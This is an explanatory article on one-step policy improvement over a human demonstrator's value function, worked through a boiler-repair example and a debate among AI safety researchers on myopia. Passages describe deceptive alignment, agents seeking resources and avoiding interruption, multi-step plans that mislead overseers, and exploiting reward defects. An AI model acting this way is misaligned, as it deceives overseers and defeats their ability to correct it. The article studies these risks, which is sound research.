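# Long-run consequences in one-step improvement on human behavior

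## Improving once on a human demonstrator

One-step policy improvement is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The system first learns to imitate a demonstrator, usually a person. It then changes its behavior once, toward the actions that led to better results when the demonstrator carried on afterwards. AI safety researchers are interested in the method because the scores that guide this change already include consequences that occur long after the action. Whether these scores give the system reasons to steer events, and which events, depends on who is assumed to act afterwards and on where the scores come from.

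### An assistant trained on a technician's records

Suppose a heating firm wants an assistant that decides what to do on repair visits. The firm has years of records from one experienced technician. Each record lists what she found, what she did, how long it took and whether the boiler was still running a month later. One-step improvement uses the recorded outcomes, which the firm would ignore if it trained the assistant only to copy her.

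In reinforcement learning, the *state*, s, is the situation at the moment of a decision, such as a boiler that has lost pressure. The *action*, a, is what the decision-maker does there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. H(a|s) is the probability that the human demonstrator takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) is that probability under any other policy. Each action brings a *reward*, r, which may be zero. Here the firm might subtract 1 for every hour of work and add 10 if the boiler still runs after a month. The reward the system measures is the *recorded reward*, and it may differ from what people want. For example, a boiler that still runs after a month but rattles all night earns the full 10.

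The *return*, G, is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the task:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The boiler example uses γ = 1.

Three quantities describe how well things go when the human is in charge. The human's state value, V^H(s), is the expected return from state s if the human makes every decision. The *demonstrator's value function*, Q^H(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a now and letting the human act from then on. The *advantage*, A^H(s, a), is how much better an action scores than the human's average action in the same state. In formulas, with s′ for the state that follows:

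Q^H(s, a) = E[r + γV^H(s′)]

V^H(s) = Σₐ H(a|s) Q^H(s, a)

A^H(s, a) = Q^H(s, a) − V^H(s)

Suppose the technician refills the system on 60 percent of visits to a boiler that has lost pressure. This takes an hour, and the boiler is running a month later half the time. On 30 percent of visits she tests for a leak, which takes two hours and works nine times in ten. On the other 10 percent she spends an hour opening the pump, then chooses between fitting a new seal, which takes another hour and always works, and putting the old one back, which takes no more time and works once in ten. She puts the old one back three times out of four.

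Refilling is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the leak test is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Once the pump is open, a new seal is worth 9 and the old seal 1. She fits a new seal a quarter of the time, so having the pump open is worth 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3, and opening it is worth −1 + 3 = 2.

| Action | How often the human takes it | Q^H | Advantage | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill | 60% | 4 | −0.7 | 4 |
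| Leak test | 30% | 7 | +2.3 | 7 |
| Open the pump | 10% | 2 | −2.7 | 8 |

The last column shows the *optimal value function*, Q*, which is the expected return of taking an action now and acting as well as possible from then on. The best possible continuation always fits a new seal, so Q* ranks opening the pump highest, while Q^H ranks it lowest. The two functions use the same rewards and cover the same time horizon. They differ only in the *continuation*, the policy assumed to act after the action being scored. For Q^H, the continuation is the person's own behavior, including her weak habits.

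### Estimating Q^H from records

The firm does not know these probabilities and has to estimate Q^H from its records. The simplest way is to find every visit on which the technician took action a in state s, add up the rewards that followed, and average the totals. This is a Monte Carlo estimate. Averaging over many visits also separates good decisions from lucky ones, which is impossible from a single record.

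In practice no two states are quite alike, so developers fit a neural network to the returns instead of keeping a table. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to do this for language models. For each message in a logged conversation, developers compute the discounted sum of the rewards that came after it and train the network to predict that sum. The robotics company Physical Intelligence does something similar for tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), people label each attempt with its outcome, and a network learns to predict from the robot's observations how many steps remain until success. In the first phase of training, the data consist of tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, so the network estimates what a person would achieve from a given point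 in the task.

Averaging needs records that run to the end. If the firm never checked on a boiler after a month, that visit has no return to average. The averages can also be noisy, because they include everything that happened after the action, much of which the action didn't affect. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, reduced the noise by blending observed rewards with the value network's earlier estimates, and found that plain averages worked somewhat worse.

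The SARSA update is the other common way to estimate Q^H. It takes its name from the five items it uses: a state, the action, the reward, the next state, and the action the human took next (s, a, r, s′, a′). After each such record it moves the estimate a little toward the reward plus the current estimate for the human's next move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a small step size. Take the records in which the technician opened the pump, and suppose the estimates for the two seals are already right. In three records out of four she put the old seal back, and the target is −1 + 1 = 0. In the fourth she fitted a new one, and the target is −1 + 9 = 8. The estimate settles at the average, which is 2, the correct Q^H. Q-learning, the best-known method for estimating Q*, differs in one place. It replaces the action the human took next with the action that has the highest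 estimate, so the target is 8 in all four records.

SARSA can learn from incomplete records. A record that ends with the pump open still helps if other records show what followed from there. But any error in the estimate for the next state and action passes into the estimate for the current one. Unlike averaging, SARSA also needs the human's next action.

Both methods require the human to have tried the action often enough for an average to be meaningful. The record must also contain what the human observed. If the technician tests for a leak only when she hears a hiss, and the records do not mention hisses, then the high value of the leak test is partly due to the hiss. Amin and colleagues assume that the robot's observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, but they acknowledge that this common simplification is generally untrue.

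One-step improvement also needs a reward, which a plain demonstration does not supply. A log of states and actions records what a person did but not how well it went. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that observe an expert's actions but never see a reward, and they note that it is unclear how such a learner could estimate the expert's values directly. Someone therefore has to choose a measure, such as hours on a timesheet, a reviewer's label, or a cost function written by an engineer. Q^H then combines the person's behavior with the designer's measure. Even if the technician was working for her customers' comfort, Q^H will still score her actions by hours and by boilers that run.

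### The update

Given Q^H, the greedy form of the update takes the highest-scoring action in every state:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q^H(s, a)

On the pressure problem the assistant would run the leak test every time, for an expected return of 7 against the technician's 4.7.

Choosing the action with the highest value is safe when the values are exact, but it can go badly wrong when they are estimated, because it favors actions whose values are overestimated. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, explain why the risk is greatest for actions that are absent from the data. A lookup table would leave such an action at its starting value of zero, whereas a neural network extrapolates from nearby cases and can give it an arbitrarily high value. They add a training penalty that pushes the values of unobserved actions below those of actions from successful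 episodes. Among other methods, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, test drawing a handful of actions from the imitation policy and carrying out the one with the highest estimated Q^H, so that the system seldom considers anything the demonstrator would not plausibly do.

The softened form of the update builds the same caution into the formula. The new policy is proportional to the human's own probability times an exponential of the advantage:

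π(a|s) = H(a|s) exp(A^H(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Here β is the *temperature*, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, the assistant would refill on 30 percent of visits instead of 60, test for a leak on 68 percent instead of 30, and open the pump on 2 percent instead of 10. An action the human never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

Peng and colleagues derive this formula from an explicit limit on how far the new policy may move. The derivation starts from an identity about total performance. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π over a whole task. Then

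J(π) − J(H) = E[A^H(s, a)], with s drawn from the states that π visits and a from π

up to the way one counts visits to states. In words, a new policy beats the human by exactly the sum of the human-relative advantages it collects on its way. The greedy assistant collects 2.3 on the pressure problem, and 4.7 + 2.3 is 7.

The right-hand side is hard to maximize because changing the policy also changes which states it visits. Peng and colleagues therefore substitute the states that the demonstrator visits, for which data exist. This substitution is accurate only while the two policies stay close, so the method caps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Solving the capped problem gives the exponential formula, in which the temperature β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the demonstrator.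 A tighter cap means a higher β.

To put the formula into a neural network, one trains the network to imitate the recorded actions as usual, except that each action gets a weight of exp(A^H / β), so the network copies good actions more strongly than bad ones. The weights can become enormous when the temperature β is low, so Peng and colleagues cap them. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), Wang and colleagues proposed weighting by exponentiated advantage in 2018.

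Other versions control the strength of the improvement in different ways. Amin and colleagues label each action in the data "better" or "worse" depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, train the robot's policy with that label as an extra input, and then run it with the label set to "better". They build on Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, where a guidance weight acts as an inverse temperature that sets how strongly the policy favors actions that are more likely under the "better" label than without it. For chat models, *Bilevel Optimization* gives a policy proportional to exp(βQ), in which β multiplies the score instead of dividing it. The formula as written omits H(a|s), the factor for the human's own habits, which keeps the new policy near the demonstrator.

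### Between imitation and full reinforcement learning

As the temperature rises, the exponential weights approach 1 and the softened update approaches H itself, which is pure imitation, or behavior cloning. Imitation ignores outcomes, so it copies good and bad habits in their original proportions. It also reproduces differences that do not matter. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) points out that two doctors who diagnose the same patient may ask their questions in a different order and cover much the same ground, which is why a language model trained on expert consultations should do more than reproduce one expert's path. Viano and colleagues argue more generally that matching an expert's return may require much less than matching the expert's every choice, because some of the choices are arbitrary. Under Q^H, two equally good questions get equal scores, so the softened update leaves them in whatever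 proportion the doctor used.

As the temperature falls toward zero, the softened update approaches the greedy choice among actions the human sometimes takes. It gets no closer than that to full reinforcement learning, because the scores are still computed as if the human takes every later action.

In the boiler example, the assistant runs the leak test on the pressure problem after one greedy improvement. Its choice at the second decision has also changed, so if the pump were open, it would now fit a new seal every time. Opening the pump therefore has a value of 8 under the assistant's policy, compared with 2 under the technician's. A second round would recompute the values for the new policy and switch from the leak test to the pump. Repeating evaluation and improvement until nothing changes leads to Q* in small problems where the values are exact. One-step improvement stops after the first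 round, so its first choice doesn't take into account the assistant's own better choices later on.

Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a step from an iteration, which is one small adjustment to a network. A single step of improvement may contain a great many iterations, run until the result stops changing. It also doesn't matter much whether the policy moves once or in several stages, as long as the values stay fixed. Two softened updates with the same Q^H and temperature are equivalent to one update at half the temperature, because their exponents add. This equivalence can fail with other measures of distance. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, construct a case in which two short moves under one fixed set of values reach policies that no single move can reach. But their chain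 of moves, in its ideal form, still uses one set of values throughout. One-step improvement differs from full reinforcement learning in how often one recomputes the values, and for which policy.

### Where the idea comes from

Ross and Bagnell, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed an influential version of the idea called AggreVaTe, short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate". It addresses a weakness in DAgger, an earlier method in which the learner acts, the expert says what he or she would have done in each situation, and the learner trains on those corrections. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a learner driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate,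 so a learner trained only to agree with the expert could learn to drive off the cliff.

AggreVaTe trains the learner to minimize the expert's cost-to-go, the total future cost if the expert takes over after the action, instead of training it to agree with the expert. (Ross and Bagnell minimize costs where others maximize rewards, and they write Q* for the expert's cost-to-go, which is Q^H here with the sign reversed.) In each training run, the current learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen moment and tries an action. The expert then finishes the task, and the system records the cost. The learner trains on all the data collected so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. The cycle repeats many times, but it always scores actions by the expert's continuation, not the learner's, so the repeated training aims at a single improvement on the expert.

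Ross and Bagnell prove that, with enough cycles and a suitable learning rule, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most the length of the task times the average error that the best available policy makes in choosing low-cost actions. They also show how the method can fail, using an example in which a short road along a narrow ledge and a longer road with no cliff both lead to the goal. The expert drives the ledge quickly and safely, so heading for the ledge has a low cost-to-go. If no policy available to the learner can stay on the ledge, the learner still heads there and eventually falls. Here Q^H overestimates how well the learner will do, whereas in the boiler example it underestimated this. Both errors arise because Q^H assumes that the expert will take all the later actions, when the learner will actually take them.

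The idea returned in 2021 in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of records with no further trials. Researchers in that field had been running many rounds of evaluation and improvement on the same data. From the second round on, they had to estimate values for policies that nobody had ever run, and the errors compounded. Gulcehre and colleagues, at DeepMind, proposed behavior value estimation, which applies SARSA to the logged transitions to learn the values of the policy that produced them, then improves on that policy only once, by acting greedily at deployment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, at New York University, described the alternatives with one template, in which K is the number of rounds of evaluation and improvement. The one-step method, K = 1, only has to evaluate the policy that produced the data. They found that it often did better than methods with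 many rounds.

### Fitted values and fresh rollouts

AggreVaTe and the offline methods of 2021 both score actions by the demonstrator's continuation, but they get their numbers in ways that have different consequences. *Fitted values* come from old logs in which only the human acted. The developers estimate Q^H once, by averaging or by SARSA, and then improve the policy against that fixed estimate. Nothing the AI does ever enters the data. *Fresh rollouts* start from a situation in which the AI itself has acted. The AI's action is really carried out, in the world or in a simulation, the human or a model of the human continues to the end, and the system records how it went. (A rollout is any such playing-forward of a task from a given point.)

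A fitted network and rollouts agree when the network's estimates are perfect and the AI picks only actions that the human often took. They differ when the AI does something new. If the assistant proposes a repair that the technician never tried, the network's score is a guess based on similar repairs, while a rollout shows the repair's actual result. Rollouts are therefore more informative, but they also give high scores to new actions that exploit a defect in the recorded reward, such as a trick that keeps a boiler running for exactly a month. Old human logs contain such a trick only if the human happened to find it. Rollouts also include the human's reactions to the AI's actions, which are missing from logs of the human working alone.

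The states differ as well. Old logs cover the situations the human got into, while the performance identity above requires the situations the AI gets into. Viano and colleagues study this gap for learners that see an expert's actions but no rewards. They prove that if one assumes only that the learner can represent the expert's value function, any algorithm limited to old trajectories needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy. A learner that can consult the expert along its own trajectories can avoid this requirement.

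Real systems sometimes move from one kind of value to the other. The Physical Intelligence robot starts with values fitted to human demonstrations. In later rounds, the developers add the robot's own attempts, along with corrections from human operators who step in, and refit the network to all the data. Amin and colleagues note that the values then shift toward a weighted mixture of the demonstrators' returns and the learned policy's. As a result, the values depend partly on how the robot itself continues, and the network no longer strictly estimates Q^H.

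## Whether a one-step update is short-sighted

The "one" in one-step improvement is the number of rounds of evaluation and improvement, not the number of steps the method looks ahead. The boiler example suggests that the method isn't short-sighted, or *myopic*, as AI safety researchers call it. An assistant that cared only about the immediate reward would never run the slow leak test, but the one-step assistant runs it every time. Some of these researchers hope that myopic systems will be safer, because a system that ignores the distant future has no reason to pursue long schemes.

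### Four meanings of "myopic"

In reinforcement learning, "myopic" usually means having a discount factor of zero. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind that trains agents this way, so that they learn to choose each action for its own reward alone. One-step improvement has a discount in two places. The values Q^H use whatever γ the designer sets for the return, which is 1 for the boilers. The update then picks the highest-scoring action in each state separately and never takes a lower score now to reach a state with higher scores later, which amounts to a discount of zero on the scores. One-step improvement is therefore myopic about Q^H, although Q^H itself includes later rewards.

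Sometimes "myopic" means that no credit passes back from later rewards to earlier actions. One-step improvement passes credit back while the developers estimate Q^H, whether by averaging or by SARSA, but not afterwards. If the assistant opens a pump, fits a new seal and earns the 10, the score for opening the pump stays at 2, because that score reflects only what the technician would do next.

Other researchers have in mind a ban on observed results, which forces an overseer to rate actions by foresight. Under MONA, the overseer's approval must not depend on what the agent's action led to. Q^H breaks that rule when it comes from fresh rollouts. Fitted values are a borderline case. They come from the outcomes of the human's actions and not the AI's, but Sebastian Farquhar, David Lindner and Rohin Shah rule out step-by-step rewards that developers work out backwards from outcomes in the blog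 post that accompanied the paper. Shah told a reader there that the choice between process and outcome feedback is "semi-orthogonal" to the choice of whether to pass rewards back in time. In the paper's main experiments, the myopic agent and the ordinary one got identical feedback, except that the ordinary agent's training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

The remaining meaning of "short-sighted" concerns how an agent reasons. An agent with *myopic reasoning* chooses actions without considering their distant consequences, however it was trained. One-step improvement neither guarantees nor rules out this kind of reasoning. For a handful of boiler faults, a lookup table with one entry per fault could choose the leak test every time without considering any consequences. A large network could make the same choice by predicting what the technician would do next and how the boiler would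 fare.

### Why the update favors long-run results

The argument that one-step improvement looks ahead has three premises:

1. Q^H(s, a) is an expected sum of rewards, including those that arrive long after the action.
2. The update makes an action more likely the higher its Q^H is, compared with the alternatives in the same state.
3. The alternatives differ in the later rewards they bring, and not only in the immediate one.

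It follows that the update favors actions for their long-run results, given that the human acts afterwards.

Premise 1 is true by definition as long as γ is above zero. Premise 2 describes both the greedy and the softened update. Premise 3 depends on the task. On the pressure problem, the immediate rewards are −1 for refilling, −2 for the leak test and −1 for opening the pump, and the expected later rewards are 5, 9 and 3. The leak test has the lowest immediate reward and the highest later rewards, so the assistant prefers it only because of the later ones. Suppose that a colleague, whose hours the firm books elsewhere, visited every customer the next day and repaired whatever was still wrong. Every boiler would be running a month later, and the update would favor refilling because it is quick. The scores would have the same long horizon, but it would not affect the choice.

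The conclusion is about which actions the update favors. It leaves open what goes on inside the system that takes them.

### A zero-discount problem in disguise

One could grant all of this and still insist that the method is myopic. Define a new reward r̃(s, a) and set it equal to Q^H(s, a). The greedy update becomes

π(s) = argmaxₐ r̃(s, a)

which is exactly the zero-discount problem that Farquhar and colleagues use to define myopic optimization. Each decision stands alone, and nothing the learner earns later affects what it learns now. On this view the scores contain all the foresight and the learner has none.

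Farquhar, Lindner and Shah make a related distinction. In "foresight-via-reward", the people who set the reward think ahead and reward actions that look useful for later. In "foresight-via-optimization", the training algorithm discovers which actions lead to later rewards. They consider foresight-via-reward much easier to control, because a person has predicted that every rewarded action will be valuable. Q^H has the form of foresight-via-reward, since the value it assigns to an action already includes long-run consequences. But that value comes from measured outcomes rather than a person's prediction, so an action can score well even if nobody understands why it works.

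A comparison that the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020 answers the objection. One agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward R. Another learns with a discount of zero, and its overseer rates each action by the optimal value function of R. In the boiler example, this overseer would rate opening the pump highest, so the myopically trained agent opens the pump and fits a new seal, as the ordinary agent does at the end of its training. Ngo argues that if planning helps the ordinary agent find high rewards, it also helps the other agent work out which actions have high values. A discount of zero in the update does not limit how far ahead the behavior reaches, because the scores can include consequences any distance into the future. The same is true when the scores are Q^H, except that the agent then runs the leak test.

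### Turning scores into rewards

Ngo went further and showed that any set of scores has an equivalent reward. Write M(s, a) for the score an overseer gives to action a in state s. The optimal value function of a reward R satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Putting M in the place of Q* and solving for the reward gives

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on this R behaves like one trained myopically on M, because M is the optimal value function for R.

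The boiler visit has two states in which someone has to decide: the pressure is low, or the pump is open. Every action except opening the pump ends the visit, and after the end there are no more scores, so the subtracted term is zero. With Q^H as the score and γ = 1, the formula gives these rewards:

| State | Action | Leads to | M = Q^H | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | Refill | End | 4 | 4 |
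| Low pressure | Leak test | End | 7 | 7 |
| Low pressure | Open the pump | Pump open | 2 | 2 − 9 = −7 |
| Pump open | New seal | End | 9 | 9 |
| Pump open | Old seal | End | 1 | 1 |

An agent with full foresight and this reward would get −7 + 9 = 2 from opening the pump and fitting a new seal, and 7 from the leak test. It therefore runs the leak test, as the one-step assistant does. With γ = 0.9, the reward for opening the pump would be 2 − 0.9 × 9 = −6.1, and the value of opening it would still be 2. With γ = 0, the rewards are the scores, which is the myopic description. For every discount, there is a reward that makes the same behavior optimal, so we can't tell whether the behavior is short-sighted from the discount used to describe the training.

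The −7 has a simple explanation. Opening the pump originally cost 1, for the hour of work. The other 6 is the gap between the best choice once the pump is open, worth 9, and the technician's average choice, worth 3. The same holds in general. Averaged over the possible next states, the converted reward is the original one minus a charge:

r − γ maxₐ′ A^H(s′, a′)

Greedy one-step improvement behaves like full reinforcement learning with a penalty for entering any state where the human tends to choose a worse action than the best one available.

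Ngo accepted several limits on the equivalence. The maximum over actions can be hard to compute when there are too many actions to check, and the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with its own training. The two kinds of training have the same optimum, but the converted reward is harder to learn from because the agent has to work out again which actions deserve credit. Shah pressed this last point and asked why anyone with good approval scores would want to undo the work of assigning credit.

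Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised a deeper objection, that the converted reward depends on actions as well as outcomes. Suppose an overseer prefers the technician to refill the system through the left-hand valve, though the boiler ends up in the same condition either way. The formula then rewards using the left-hand valve, which no reward for outcomes alone could do. Outcome rewards are the main source of worry, because an agent that maximizes some outcome often has reason to gather resources and avoid interruption. Turner added that the equivalence also holds for an agent that gets random scores between 0 and 1 and always takes the highest. The formula supplies a reward that this agent's behavior maximizes, but that doesn't show that the agent seeks power. He said an argument about approval has to use specific facts about how the overseer arrives at it.

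The objection holds against the general claim that approval and reward are equivalent, but not in the case of Q^H. If the recorded reward depends only on outcomes, the converted reward does too, because the fee depends only on the state the action leads to. The equivalence is therefore more informative about one-step improvement than about approval in general.

### Rating actions in hindsight

In what Ngo calls *semi-myopia*, the overseer waits until an episode is over and then rates each action separately, knowing what happened. In his example, an agent sends an email. A fully myopic overseer has to rate the email before any reply comes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer can give 0 when the email is sent and a reward when the reply arrives, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. A semi-myopic overseer reads the reply and then rates the email. Each rating still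 affects only its own action, so the training algorithm remains myopic even though the ratings use hindsight.

Q^H is close to this. It too attaches one number to each action, after the results are known. The main difference is who acts between the action and the result. A semi-myopic overseer watches what the agent itself went on to do, while Q^H assumes that the human took over. Once the assistant has learned to fit new seals, the ways of scoring come apart on the decision to open the pump:

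| Way of scoring | Who acts afterwards | Results behind the score | Score for opening the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The assistant | The assistant's | 8 |
| Semi-myopic rating | The assistant | The assistant's, as the overseer judges them | 8, if the overseer uses the firm's measure |
| Q^H from fresh rollouts | The technician | Those of the assistant's action | 2 |
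| Q^H from old records | The technician | Those of her own visits | 2 |
| Approval at the time of the action | Whoever the overseer expects | None | Depends on the overseer's forecast |

Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether rating actions in hindsight undermines myopic training. Shah held that a fair comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning gives the overseer the same information in both cases, so if a developer would wait until the end of the episode to give rewards, a myopic overseer may wait too. Ngo replied that waiting defeats one of the main purposes of myopic training. If several actions in a row mislead the overseer into thinking that the final state is excellent, the overseer will approve of them all in hindsight, and training will reinforce them, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Shah agreed that an overseer who fears such a plan should not let the episode run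 that long before rating it.

One-step improvement on Q^H reinforces a plan of this kind only if the human would complete it. In this respect it is more short-sighted than semi-myopia, though it relies just as heavily on measured results. Human raters can also mark down a repair whose method they dislike, but Q^H is lower for such a repair only if the recorded reward includes the method.

### Training and reasoning

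Ngo, Shah and Abram Demski, who has tried to define myopia formally, all doubt that myopic training is likely to produce myopic reasoning. Ngo argues that myopic training can produce a capable agent only if the overseer's scores reflect long-term consequences, and that an agent learning to predict those scores benefits from thinking about the consequences too. Shah agrees, but thinks the benefit of myopic training is that it makes small errors in approval less dangerous.

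Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment, cares more about whether a model reasons myopically than about whether its training was myopic. He sees myopic reasoning as a remedy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. He thinks it plausible that a non-myopic training procedure could produce a myopic agent. He wants an agent whose objective concerns only its own output, not the output's effects on the world. His example is an agent that tries to answer as closely as possible to HCH, an idealized human who can consult copies of himself, each of which can consult further copies. Such an agent could do well on long tasks without having a long-term goal.

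Demski found this use of "myopic" too generous. If imitation counts as myopic whatever it imitates, then an agent that imitates a Q-learning system is myopic, even though it does not differ significantly from Q-learning. Hubinger answered that the two could differ internally. An imitator would reproduce the Q-learner's odd habits, while a model pursuing the reward would drop them. By that test, one-step improvement moves away from what Hubinger wants, because imitation copies the technician's habit of refilling and the update removes it for lowering reward.

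Under Demski's own definition, an objective is myopic if decisions made at different times give the same future reward different weights. One-step improvement with γ = 1 is non-myopic by this definition, because every decision gives every future reward the same weight. The boiler assistant's two decisions do conflict, but only because they rest on different forecasts of who will choose the seal. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* judges none of Demski's definitions strong enough to rule out deception.

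An agent with a discount of zero can still behave far-sightedly, depending on how it reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger (2021), describes a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode and a loss of 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. But the agent may reason that its predecessor thinks as it does, so if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it has already lost 10. Not pressing then looks better by 9. The agent may also refrain if the loss instead falls on every step after the thousandth and it doesn't know which step it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past the thousandth, it won't press. Xu and Hubinger conclude that myopic training may produce myopic reasoning but is not sufficient for it.

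Selecting among whole policies can also bring back long-run incentives. *LCDT* cites work by Krueger and colleagues in which short-term rewards and a discount factor of zero did not fully remove these incentives. A firm using one-step improvement could easily reintroduce them by training five assistants at different temperatures and keeping the one with the best record on real visits. The choice would then depend on how each assistant followed up its own actions, which Q^H leaves out.

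### Evidence from models trained one step at a time

Language models provide a test of whether training on single steps produces systems that look ahead. In pretraining, a model is scored on how well it predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word. This doesn't match myopic training exactly, because training also adjusts the computations at earlier positions to reduce errors on later tokens. Still, pretraining does not reward the model for where a sentence ends up, and Farquhar and colleagues cite the coherent paragraphs these models write as a sign that myopically trained agents can behave with longer horizons.

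*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a language model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. Qwen-3 models that plan represent a word such as "accountant" in advance, which makes them write "an" instead of "a". This ability grows with size across models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often settle on the rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom plan far ahead.

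*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also finds an effect of model size. It trains simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's internal state, either at the end of the first line or at the start of the second. In Gemma-3 models, the classifiers at the end of the first line are more accurate, by 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and by 0.38 at 27 billion. Size is not the only factor, though. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a difference between two models of about the same size, both of which learned to predict the next token. Gemma2 9B has an internal feature for words that rhyme with "night", which also becomes active at the line break, where the model could plan the next rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature, but it stays inactive there, and intervening on the model's internal state at the line break does not change the rhyme.

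How short-sighted a model is seems to depend less on the training signal than on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's internal states share with the text it produces later, and compared training on the next token with training on several tokens at once. Predicting several tokens made the models only modestly less short-sighted, while whether the task needed a long horizon had more effect. The measure detects statistical dependence, which planning would produce but which does not prove that the model plans.

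On the other side, *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) argues that next-token learning is short-sighted and fails to capture plans that a model needs. In one of its tasks, the model has to write two children from a family tree and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent before writing the children. During training, however, the model is given the first child before it predicts the second, so it can learn which children go together without representing the parent. This shortcut removes the pressure to plan and requires far more training data.

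Chess offers a closer parallel to Q^H. The network Leela Chess Zero learns, position by position, from the moves a search program preferred and from the results of games, so its training targets already reflect long-run consequences, as Q^H does. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Jenner and colleagues found that this network represents the best coming moves up to three moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. The network learned to look ahead from targets attached to single positions, as one would expect from Ngo's comparison.

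None of these studies trained a policy on a human's value function and then looked for planning inside the policy. But a one-step assistant built on a language model starts as an imitator with whatever ability to look ahead it gained in pretraining, and the update then favors the actions that turn out well in the long run.

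## How much a single improvement step can achieve

If the firm knows Q^H exactly, an assistant that takes the highest-scoring action in every state achieves at least as much expected recorded reward as the technician, whatever state it starts in. This is the *policy improvement theorem*. The size of the gain depends largely on how often the technician would have followed through on the assistant's choices.

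### The guarantee

Write π for the greedy policy and V^π(s) for the expected return from state s when the assistant makes every decision. The theorem is that V^π(s) ≥ V^H(s) for every s. The proof starts with the technician in charge and hands her decisions to the assistant one at a time:

V^H(s) ≤ Q^H(s, π(s))

= E[r₀ + γV^H(s₁)]

≤ E[r₀ + γQ^H(s₁, π(s₁))]

= E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V^H(s₂)]

≤ … ≤ V^π(s)

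The first line holds because the technician's value in a state is an average of her actions' scores, and the best score is at least as high as the average. The second line applies the definition of Q^H, with the assistant choosing once and the technician acting from s₁ onward. The same reasoning applies in s₁, so the expected return can't fall if the assistant chooses there too. Repeating this argument lets the assistant make every decision without lowering the expected return. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks the contribution of the remaining steps toward zero.

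On the boiler problems, the expected return rises from 4.7 to 7 when the pressure is low, and from 3 to 9 when the pump is open. The proof also applies to the softened update, because moving probability toward higher-scoring actions can't lower the average score.

In *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) apply this unrolling to a more general update, which chooses actions by planning h actions ahead and assuming that the old policy takes over after that. They show that the new policy is strictly better in at least one state unless the old one was already optimal, and that one round multiplies the largest remaining gap to the optimal value by at most γ^h. With γ = 0.99, ordinary one-step improvement (h = 1) is guaranteed to close only 1 percent of the gap, while planning 100 actions ahead is guaranteed to close 63 percent. As h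 grows without limit, a single round reaches the optimum, but each round needs more computation.

### Where the gain comes from

The *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, gives the exact size of the gain. It is the full form of the identity behind the softened update:

J(π) − J(H) = E[A^H(s₀, a₀) + γA^H(s₁, a₁) + γ²A^H(s₂, a₂) + …]

The states and actions on the right are the ones that occur when π acts throughout. The proof is by cancellation. On average, A^H(s₀, a₀) equals r₀ + γV^H(s₁) − V^H(s₀), the next term equals γr₁ + γ²V^H(s₂) − γV^H(s₁), and so on. In the sum, every V^H term except the first cancels, which leaves the return of π minus V^H(s₀). The lemma holds for any two policies, including a new one that is worse than the human.

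It also measures the mismatch between an action's score, which assumes that the technician takes over, and the result when the assistant keeps acting. The two differ by all the later advantages:

V^π(s) − Q^H(s, π(s)) = E[γA^H(s₁, a₁) + γ²A^H(s₂, a₂) + …]

For the greedy policy with exact scores, every term on the right is zero or positive, so the scores match or underestimate what the assistant will achieve. The terms can be negative if the learner can't choose freely in every state, which is usual when one neural network handles all the states.

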